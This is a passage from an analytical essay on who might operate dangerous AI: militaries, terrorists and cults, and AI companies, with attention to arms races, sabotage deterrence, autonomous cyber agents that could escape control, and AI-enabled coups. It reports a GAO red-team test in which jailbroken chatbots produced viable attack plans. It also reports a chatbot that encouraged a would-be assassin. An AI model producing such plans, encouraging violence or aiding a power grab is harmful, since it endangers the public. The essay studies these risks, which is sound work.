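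Still, the case is a useful test of the Shenzhen understanding. Humans were involved throughout: an analyst asked the question, commanders gave orders and troops prepared to carry them out. A rule requiring only human involvement would have allowed all of it. Someone prevented the boarding by checking the evidence in time. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

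The same mistake would be far more dangerous in a nuclear crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI in the systems that inform leaders could give them false confidence in the information they receive. Even if a president personally decided whether to use nuclear weapons, as the 2024 understanding requires, he or she might order a strike based on false information generated by AI.

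### Less time to decide, and the fear of falling behind

Rivalry makes such checks harder to keep because they take time. If one country's weapons can find and strike targets in minutes, its enemy has to respond as quickly or risk losing its own weapons before it can use them. Each side then has reason to automate more, and whichever does so first puts pressure on the other to follow.

Human hesitation has been valuable before. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he had no proof. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles. A machine could apply the same rule, but its designers would have to think of it beforehand.

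Fear of falling behind affects decisions long before any crisis. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 that more than 1,300 AI workers had called for the United States to slow development, and that opponents in and outside the Trump administration had replied, "What about China?" These opponents believe the United States is about six months ahead and fear losing that lead.

How hard it would be to escape this problem depends on what each government wants. Suppose both governments would rather both test carefully than both rush, but each most fears being the only one to wait. If each would wait as long as the other did, reliable information about the rival's projects could be enough to slow both down. But if each would rush to get ahead even when sure the other was waiting, information alone would not help. They would need an agreement with penalties, and nothing announced in Washington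 or Shenzhen comes close to that.

The fear may also be exaggerated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that talk of a race may be more rhetoric than reality, and that companies selling military AI may have inflated the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that at most one country could win, and it might not be the United States. But a rival can't safely dismiss Hegseth's talk of a race as rhetoric, since he has attached budgets and deadlines to it.

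### Cyber agents built to spread

Rivalry could endanger everyone more directly if it led states to build fully autonomous AI systems for attacking computer networks. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that governments have two reasons to build such agents. The agents could put powerful pressure on an enemy by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. They could also serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates even if an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. This second use would appeal most to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

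Dubber and Lazar expect these pressures to push states into using such agents before fully testing them. Losing control of one could be worse than losing control of a robot tank, because software can copy itself and doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

Governments have already lost control of simpler cyberweapons. In 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a destructive program called NotPetya, which could not plan or adapt but still spread around the world and did about $10 billion in damage. Its victims included Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, which shows that a government may release something that unintentionally harms its own side.

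Governments also have a reason to be careful, because rich countries depend on much the same software as their enemies. An advanced agent would also be harder to spread than NotPetya, because the biggest models are too large for ordinary computers. It would have to find a data centre to run in or rely on a smaller, weaker model. This obstacle will shrink as small models improve. An agent kept secret would fail as a deterrent, as a secret doomsday machine would, because enemies would not know about it, though the Soviet Union still built Perimeter in secret.

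Dubber and Lazar want states to prevent others from obtaining such agents, research ways to disable one that escapes, and give essential services manual backups. The backups seem the easiest to arrange because they require no trust between rivals and also protect against ordinary hackers.

### How a small war could become a great-power war

The three countries might also come to fight one another through a conflict that none of them started. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine how smaller wars could draw in great powers and how AI might make that more likely. Their first model follows a single conflict through a chain of events:

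**chance of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate × (1 − chance of de-escalation)**

They give no numbers for these terms, but an invented example shows how the model works. Suppose that once a regional war has begun, there is a 20% chance that great powers join opposite sides, a 25% chance that this creates pressure for direct war, and a 95% chance that leaders defuse the pressure. The chance of great-power war is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If AI left leaders with less time and worse information, and they succeeded only 90% of the time, the chance would double to 0.5%. That would raise the overall risk about as much as doubling the number of regional wars.

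Kempkey and colleagues note that no proxy war became a direct great-power war during the Cold War. They attribute this to contact between the rivals, hours to decide, shared nuclear red lines, and enough distance between patrons and the groups they backed. AI could weaken several of these at once. For example, autonomous weapons make it harder for a patron to deny responsibility, and fake videos could undermine communication in a crisis.

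A second model uses the general instability that smaller wars create, rather than the effects of each war. It multiplies this instability by the usual rate of crises between great powers and by the chance that a crisis becomes a war. Smaller wars can also serve as testing grounds. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. There were 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

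Kempkey and colleagues judge it likely that smaller wars will raise the risk, but they do not estimate by how much. They also treat the pathways as independent, although some share causes. AI could also help leaders verify information and manage crises. The researchers' conclusion is better read as a reason to watch places such as the South China Sea and the border between India and Pakistan than as a forecast of war.

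### Deterrence by sabotaging rival AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using rivalry as a safeguard. They think that a state with AI far superior to everyone else's could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten other states, so those states would have reason to stop the project. The three call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

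Rivals would first spy on the project. If it seemed to be heading for dominance, they could secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A government that expected this would not try for dominance. To reduce the danger of a wider war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow some form of inspection.

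The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. The earlier formula for Kahn's doomsday machine also applies here. A government holds back if *p × L* is greater than *(1 − p) × G*, where *p* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, *L* is what the government loses if it does, and *G* is what it gains from dominance. In nuclear war, the loss is so large that even a small *p* is enough to deter. Under MAIM, the government would lose chips, money and time but might gain power over all its rivals. If it values that gain at ten times the possible loss, sabotage has to work more than about 91% of the time to deter it.

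Sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable. A rival's progress in AI is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion because it happens mostly inside buildings and may come from better algorithms, which satellites can't see. A government could also spread its training over many sites or keep backup copies of a model. The threat becomes stronger if sabotage might lead to a nuclear war, but governments would then be deterred by the danger of war rather than by the sabotage itself.

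Without a clear threshold, a state might also wrongly believe that its rival was close to dominance and attack an ordinary commercial data centre. The false report about the Chinese ship shows how such a belief could arise. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics that deterrence can work without perfectly clear thresholds. They have a point, since nuclear powers have often been vague about what would make them attack. But those powers could usually count on hearing about an attack after it happened, while under MAIM they would have to judge what a rival is about to achieve.

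The proposal's main assumption is that the governments of great powers could realistically seek domination, and that each one's fear of the others is the main obstacle. The proposal would offer less protection if the two leaders in AI agreed to share control over everyone else.

### Is this an arms race?

Hegseth's strategy refers to "the AI arms race". Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the label is wrong. In an arms race, countries greatly increase their military spending or forces in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War. Scharre found nothing similar in AI. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the defence budget. AI is also a general technology with mostly civilian uses, more like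 electricity than a missile.

The numbers have grown since. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, which covers drones and other hardware as well as research. That is still only about 1.4% of its total request, so Scharre's argument holds fairly well on spending. It has weakened in other respects, because the Pentagon now plans a command for autonomous warfare and has a written policy that speed matters more than the risk of imperfect alignment.

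Scharre described competition in AI as a *security dilemma*, in which each country's attempts to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. He worried most that countries would cut testing short for fear of falling behind and put unsafe systems into service. That risk does not depend on how much anyone spends. If he is right, counting weapons would do little to reduce the danger, and the rivals would do better to agree on how thoroughly to test a system before using it. All three have an interest in such an agreement, because a country whose military AI attacks the wrong target can end up in a war it did not choose.

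## Could a terrorist group, a cult or a lone attacker run one?

Terrorists have less to fear from retaliation than governments do, but most have no reason to want everyone dead, because they want to change the world or protect their own people. The RAND analyst Brian Jenkins wrote in 1975 that terrorists want many people watching, not many people dead, but the attacks of September 11, 2001 showed that some groups want both.

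The people a group claims to fight for also limit what it can do. Kempkey and colleagues point out that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, which they risk losing if they kill indiscriminately. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the American research institute CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian similarly say that Islamic State would not want a disease to spread among its own supporters. They worry more about cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters to lose. The FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society as a whole and want to bring about its collapse.

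### Ideologies that could justify extinction

Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism and unconventional weapons, asked in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) whether terrorists could destroy humanity. They think at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people almost certainly want to exterminate the species, whether from despair, delusion or private beliefs. But one person acting alone is much less likely to succeed than a group, and every member of a group would have to share the wish. Few ideologies could persuade them to, and Kallenborn and Ackerman name three.

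They call one of these *cathartic utopianism*, the belief that a corrupt world has to end before a better one can begin. It appears at the extremes of most major religions, in some new religious movements and among groups that expect beings from space to save them. Many believers think a chosen few will survive, and most only prepare for an end that they expect God or someone else to bring. In Heaven's Gate, one of the article's examples, 39 members killed themselves in California in 1997 because they expected a spacecraft to collect their souls, but the group killed no one else. The danger to other people comes from believers who think they have to start the catastrophe themselves.

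*Extreme environmentalism* is the belief that humanity, or at least civilisation, has to disappear so that the rest of nature can flourish. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto described humans as an alien species and a cancer. A small American group called RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members. Police in Chicago arrested its two young leaders in 1972, before they had hurt anyone.

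Finally, *strong negative utilitarianism* is an ethical theory that puts reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that it seems to require a ruler who could kill everyone painlessly to do so, since the dead do not suffer. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no group or individual attacker who had explicitly adopted the theory. Guy Edward Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, held a similar view. He believed that life contains too much suffering to be worth creating or continuing. He acted largely alone and attacked a single building, and the bomb killed him and injured four other people.

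*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims an attacker might have: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. People with the same motive can choose different aims. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to end industrial civilisation, whereas the Gaia Liberation Front wanted human extinction. The aim also affects the choice of weapon. RISE, for example, could not use anything that would have made the planet uninhabitable for its own members.

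Torres's four aims do not include domination, which Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss separately. World power remains far beyond the reach of a small group, but they see no reason to think that the leader of an extremist group would turn it down if it became attainable.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other known group to combining an apocalyptic motive with serious means. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, was a yoga teacher who began gathering followers in Tokyo in 1984. He mixed Buddhist and Hindu teachings with the Book of Revelation and the prophecies of Nostradamus. At first he predicted a world war. Later, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, he came to believe that Aum had to start it and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. He also taught that killing people with bad karma could benefit them spiritually, so his followers could think of murder as a kindness.

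Aum killed people well before it had unusual weapons. In 1989, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer preparing a case against the group, along with his wife and baby son. In February 1990, Asahara and 24 followers stood for the Japanese parliament, and all lost. Aum then began trying to acquire weapons that could kill many people.

Aum had more money and talent than almost any other terrorist group. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. Full-time members handed over their property, and Aum also ran businesses, including computer shops. American Senate investigators put its assets at about $1 billion in 1995, though that figure is very rough. Its scientists included Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology at Kyoto University, and Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist from the University of Tsukuba. Its legal status as a religion made the police slow to investigate.

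Most of what Aum tried failed. It repeatedly released what it thought were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo, but killed nobody. Members travelled to Zaire in 1992, reportedly to look for the Ebola virus, and bought a sheep farm in Australia where they hoped to find uranium. The cult also looked for nuclear weapons and a device that could cause earthquakes. Its chemists did make sarin, but when members tried to kill the leader of a rival religious movement with it, they badly poisoned one of their own. In June 1994, members killed eight people by releasing sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult.

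On March 20, 1995, with a police raid imminent, five Aum members released sarin on subway trains heading for Tokyo's government district. Kallenborn and Ackerman count 13 deaths and thousands of injuries. Other counts of the dead range from 12 to 14, partly because some victims died much later. The police raided Aum's buildings two days after the attack, and in 2018 Japan executed Asahara and 12 followers.

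Aum had trained scientists and perhaps a billion dollars, and it worked for years, but it killed just over 20 people with chemical weapons and none with biological ones. A month after the Tokyo attack, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb he and one accomplice had built.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI would have made Aum far deadlier. AI might well have corrected some of the cult's scientific mistakes, especially in biology, but many of its failures had little to do with missing facts. Asahara jumped from one project to another and chose some of them because of prophecies. The cult kept the work within a small circle because asking outsiders for help would have exposed it. A chatbot could have replaced some of that outside help, but Asahara could have ignored its advice as he ignored his scientists' advice.

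### Three pathways to catastrophe

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists could cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The most obvious is an *existential attack*. The attackers might use a weapon of their own, and Kallenborn and Ackerman consider biotechnology the only existing technology that is even plausible for this, because an infectious disease spreads by itself. Even a very contagious disease would face natural limits and a medical response. More speculatively, the attackers might create or take over an artificial superintelligence, an AI better than people at every mental task. They could also attack indirectly by tricking nuclear powers into fighting one another.

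An *existential spoiler* is an attack on something that protects humanity from another danger. For example, if a huge asteroid were approaching Earth, a saboteur who delayed the launch of a mission to deflect it could cause everyone's death without directly hurting anybody. This works only if the asteroid is already on its way and there is no time for another attempt. Bombing a climate summit would achieve much less, because governments could meet again a few weeks later.

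In cases of *systemic harm*, terrorists make a global catastrophe more likely without wanting one. A large attack might lead governments to ban research that they later need against a natural pandemic, or to spend so much on counterterrorism that they neglect other threats. Kallenborn and Ackerman also imagine a state overreacting by hastily removing the safeguards from a superintelligence so that it can hunt down a terrorist group. Emergency surveillance could also become permanent and turn into a dictatorship, in which case the attack would have helped a state achieve domination.

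The table condenses their reasoning about what each pathway requires.

| Pathway | Does the attacker have to want a global catastrophe? | Skill and resources | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack with the group's own weapon | Usually | Extremely high | Lower |
| Existential attack by provoking a nuclear war | Usually | High | High, since rivals have to be close to war already |
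| Existential spoiler | Not always | Often modest | Very high |
| Systemic harm | No | From low to very high | Very high for a group with few skills |

Pathways that are easier to attempt depend more on luck, so Kallenborn and Ackerman judged it extremely unlikely, though not impossible, that terrorists would cause such harm in the near to medium term. Ackerman told the University at Albany that the danger was not something to lose sleep over (Stone, 2023, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*). He considered spoilers much more plausible than direct attacks.

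### What has changed since 2023

The article predicted that AI might lower these barriers considerably, and in some respects it has. The assumption that an attacker needs a group has weakened most. AI agents already do much of the work in hacking campaigns that once took a team, and an agent running on the attacker's own computer is much less likely than a human accomplice to refuse, back out or go to the police. The need to recruit people who share an extreme ideology therefore protects us less than it did, at least against attacks carried out entirely on computers. Physical attacks still require people to obtain and move things.

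Kallenborn and Ackerman also wrote that terrorists would struggle to acquire a superintelligence if creating one took a huge data centre, but might manage it if a laptop and a cloud connection were enough. Training a frontier model now costs far more than any terrorist group can afford, but anyone can download an open-weight model that is only months behind. If a developer published the weights of a system that could threaten humanity, terrorists would not need to create one. No AI system known at the end of 2026 could destroy humanity by itself, so this remains hypothetical.

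Provoking a war may have become somewhat easier. The AI-generated report about a Chinese ship was an honest mistake, but a group could exploit the same weakness by planting false evidence. The group would still need a crisis in which leaders were ready to believe that evidence.

However, AI has not made an asteroid any more likely to arrive when a saboteur wants one, and there is no sign that it has made the wish for human extinction common. The judgment that extinction is extremely unlikely still seems right for the next few years. That judgment now depends more on how hard it is for a novice with an AI model to do the physical work.

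### Two trials with novices

Two trials published in February 2026 measured uplift in biology, and they seem at first to contradict each other. In the first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, while others had only the internet.

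The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also been scored on four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

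A ratio can be misleading without the underlying scores. A fourfold improvement in accuracy could mean going from about 5% to 21%, which is still mostly wrong, or from about 20% to 83%, which is mostly right. The trial also tested only answers to questions, and nobody had to make anything.

The second trial took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Novices with and without access to AI attempted a linked series of practical tasks. Access to AI did not make them more likely to complete the series. Participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This makes sense if the hard part was *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by watching and practising, such as judging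 by eye whether cells are healthy.

This result is only partly reassuring, because so few people in either group finished the series that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The models were also from mid-2025, and the participants had little training in using them. A practised user with a newer model might do better.

The two findings are compatible if an attack needs both knowledge and practical skill. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a novice has a 10% chance of getting the knowledge right, a 5% chance of doing the practical work and a 20% chance of going undetected. The chance of all three is:

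**0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.1%**

If AI makes the novice four times as likely to get the knowledge right, the overall chance also rises fourfold, but only to 0.4%. Even perfect knowledge would raise it to at most 1%, because the other two steps would be no easier. An experienced scientist is much more likely to have the practical skill, so the same help would add more to that person's overall chance.

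#### A government test of four chatbots

Conventional attacks require less practical skill than biological ones. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested the AI models Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in the spring of 2026 and published the results in November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Its investigators posed as attackers and used well-known techniques to get around the models' safeguards. They randomly assigned each model to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid.

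Within 12 hours, all four models gave the investigators plans that the GAO considered viable, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The investigators checked the information through research and surveillance, and consulted a bomb squad commander. The companies told the GAO that they had since strengthened their safeguards.

The test shows that the safeguards were weak, but it is poor evidence that the models make attackers more capable. The investigators ran it once for each model and had no comparison group using only a search engine. They also didn't require anyone to obtain materials or carry out a plan, the stages at which many real attackers fail.

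### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Attackers have been using chatbots for several years, at first more for company than for expertise. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II and had discussed his plan with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. It encouraged him, but he would have needed no special knowledge to buy a crossbow. Byman and Subrahmanian think such emotional reinforcement may be AI's most important social effect on extremism, though they add that most isolated people never become terrorists.

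More recent attackers have used AI for practical help. American police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*. The driver died and seven other people were injured. Bartkus used an AI chat program to research explosives before the Palm Springs bombing. Indian investigators say the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada also used AI to plan mass shootings.

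It is hard to tell how much difference the chatbots made. Kempkey and colleagues cite several attacks and plots from 2025 but find little evidence that AI produced better results than older sources of information would have. In one of them, a supporter of Islamic State killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day by driving a truck into a crowd. AI may have helped with the planning, but attackers had used trucks in the same way for years.

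These people operated AI only in a weak sense, since they asked it questions and did the rest themselves. None is known to have given an AI agent a violent goal and left it to act, which would be much closer to running a malicious AI system.

#### Boko Haram

Armed groups may be ahead of individuals in using AI. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews in 2025 and 2026 with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria. They told Juelich that the group had begun using AI years earlier. Her full study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction, according to dexteringram's *the handler was the app*.

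In one case, a commander wanted his fighters to jump motorcycles over the trenches around Nigerian military bases, where many of them had died. He had seen a similar jump in a film and asked a chatbot how to do it. The chatbot gave engineering advice that the group might not have found otherwise, and after long practice the fighters captured a base.

Interviews with former members are valuable because few outsiders can observe such a group. But memories are unreliable, and nobody can know whether the fighters would have found another way across. Boko Haram wants to rule territory in West Africa, so its success with AI is better evidence about mass harm than about extinction.

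### Will AI make catastrophic terrorism more likely?

Kempkey and colleagues try to answer this with the expected-harm formula described earlier. They look at three ways wars and AI together could increase terrorism. Fighters can learn skills in war zones and take them elsewhere, AI can help people plan attacks, and it can help separate groups coordinate. They judge how likely each factor is to increase, now and as AI improves.

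| Route | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely to rise, now or later | Likely to rise now, highly likely later | Unlikely to rise now, a realistic possibility later |
| AI help with planning | A realistic possibility now, likely later | A realistic possibility now, likely later | Unlikely to rise now, a realistic possibility later |
| AI help with coordination | A realistic possibility later | A realistic possibility later | A realistic possibility later |

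The terms come from a scale used by British intelligence, on which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75% and a "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. They describe the chance that a factor rises at all, so even a "highly likely" increase could be very small. All the later ratings assume that armed groups get hold of sufficiently capable AI.

Severity, which matters most for a threat to humanity, has the lowest ratings. Bomb-making manuals were freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because attackers still had to obtain materials and use them without getting caught. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions. A human mentor can too, but might be an informant. Kempkey and colleagues therefore think AI offers the flexibility of a mentor with the secrecy of working alone, although that secrecy is incomplete on a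 commercial service.

About nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries already in conflict, so research on war zones helps correct the usual picture of a lone attacker in a rich country. Skills can spread quickly without AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. People have so far carried such skills from one conflict to another, and the researchers do not yet see advanced AI capabilities spreading like this. If those capabilities do start to spread this way, the first terrorist group to run a dangerous AI system may well be an experienced militia.

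The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich, starts from an imagined attack and works backwards to its causes. In the imagined attack, terrorists use AI to carry out a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. The paper examines mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to such an event, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur, and sets out two hypothetical scenarios.

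Many warnings in this field are too vague to test, so predictions that can turn out to be wrong are welcome. The focus on other people's mistakes also fits the evidence about terrorists' resources and skills. A group that cannot train its own model depends on what others build, publish and fail to protect, so developers and governments can affect its opportunities even if nobody can change its motive.

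### The case that terrorism will stay mostly conventional

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They argue that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology because they are short of money and a failed experiment can expose the whole group. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade. Even the September 11 attacks combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attacks. But terrorists are good at adopting technology that others have already made cheap and reliable, as Islamic State did with social media.

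On this view, AI will mostly help with propaganda, recruitment, fraud and translation. It will also make inexperienced attackers somewhat more competent, but it can't give them steady nerves or a group they can trust. Governments, too, will use AI to find suspicious purchases and connect scattered evidence. Byman and Subrahmanian warn that this could lead to a surveillance state.

Somewhat more competent attackers could still kill many more people. In Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies compares similar kinds of attacks with very different death tolls. By his count, the Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The 2015 attack in San Bernardino killed 14, and Islamic State's attacks in Paris the same year killed 130. Brobst attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI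 can help with. He wants AI companies to take conventional weapons as seriously as biological and nuclear ones.

Still, terrorism would have to become much deadlier to kill as many people as governments have. Even if AI raised terrorism's average yearly death toll tenfold, that toll would be about a seventh of the lowest estimate for government killing.

The sceptics' argument is persuasive about typical terrorists, who want political change and already have weapons that work. It is less persuasive about someone like Asahara, who wanted a war that no ordinary bomb could start. Aum spent years on exotic weapons despite repeated failures. Past averages are a poor guide to such people because there have been so few of them.

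A small improvement in their chances could also matter a lot. Suppose 500 people or groups each try once to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.5%. If AI raised each attempt's chance to 1 in 1,000, nearly all would still fail, but the chance of at least one success would be about 39%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The trials in biology give some idea of how AI changes one step of an attack, but there is no comparable evidence on how many people would try.

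## Could an AI company, or people inside it, be the operator?

Terrorists and cults may want to harm humanity, but they depend on models that other people build. The leading AI companies have the strongest models but almost nothing to gain from killing people, so a company as a whole is unlikely to deliberately cause extinction or mass harm. The more realistic danger is domination, in which a few people at the top of a company use its models to seize power, perhaps without most of their colleagues knowing.

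### What a company would gain or lose

A company needs customers who are alive and able to pay, and Anthropic and OpenAI also need investors. In September 2026, both were preparing to sell shares to the public in offerings that could break records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). They had to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. An attack on the public would ruin both efforts. Police could also arrest the company's executives and courts could freeze its accounts, which is much harder to do to a government with an army.

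These pressures work less well against profitable harm. Tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes for decades after their own scientists had linked smoking to cancer. Millions of their customers died, though the companies did not want them to. An AI company could likewise release a model it knew criminals would misuse, because waiting would cost it sales. It would share the blame for the harm without being the operator.

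Ruling people can be profitable too. The East India Company began as a trading firm, won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and by the early 19th century had more than 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. But it did so under a charter from the British state, which took over its territories in 1858 after a rebellion. No AI company has an army, so one that wanted to rule would have to build an armed force, take control of someone else's or work with a government that had one.

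### What the companies learn before anyone else

AI companies usually find out what a new model can do before any government does. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This programme was called Project Glasswing. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September, OpenAI initially limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers.

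Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos, which a company that wanted to cause harm would not do. But it also gained a reputation for caution, and the public had to trust it with a hacking tool that few others could match. That advantage ended about five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, when, as described earlier, anyone could download a model with roughly similar hacking ability.

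Mythos Preview was also good at cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers found with the model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the findings without endangering anyone.

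#### The discoveries of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and said that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

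Anyone who broke widely used cryptography might be able to read private messages or forge the signatures that prove a payment is genuine. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had told the government about similar but lesser progress.

Officials were alarmed. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, had asked both companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. On December 8, the NSA pushed back on these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA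 says it isn't slowing AI*). The public therefore doesn't know exactly what the government asked for or whether the companies complied.

The companies' behaviour is somewhat reassuring, since a company that planned to exploit such a discovery would have kept quiet about it. But outsiders would not know if a company had done that. VandeHei notes that the companies secure and police themselves, though he also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

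Telling the government about these discoveries also gives them to another possible operator. The NSA protects American networks, but it also breaks other countries' codes, and an unpublished weakness would help it do so. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worry about China stealing the research for the same purpose. An intelligence agency is more likely to use these discoveries against other people than the companies that made them are.

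### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take control of a country. They think the most likely culprits are the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people. In August 1991, Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even established dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse orders, leak plans or go on strike.

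A simple example shows how much that help matters. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 people, each of whom has an 80% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is:

**0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%**

Suppose a plotter needs 20 people, and each independently has an 80% chance of going along. The chance that all of them do is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If AI systems replaced 17 of them, the chance would rise to 0.8³, or about 51%. People's decisions are not actually independent, because officers often wait to see what others do, but a plotter who needs fewer people still faces fewer possible refusals.

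#### The steps of the argument

Davidson and colleagues assume that AI systems will surpass the best human experts in skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. A company could run many copies of these systems. They estimate that by 2030 one project might run 1 billion to 10 billion copies, if each used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. That efficiency is a big assumption, but even a thousandth of the lower figure would be a million expert workers.

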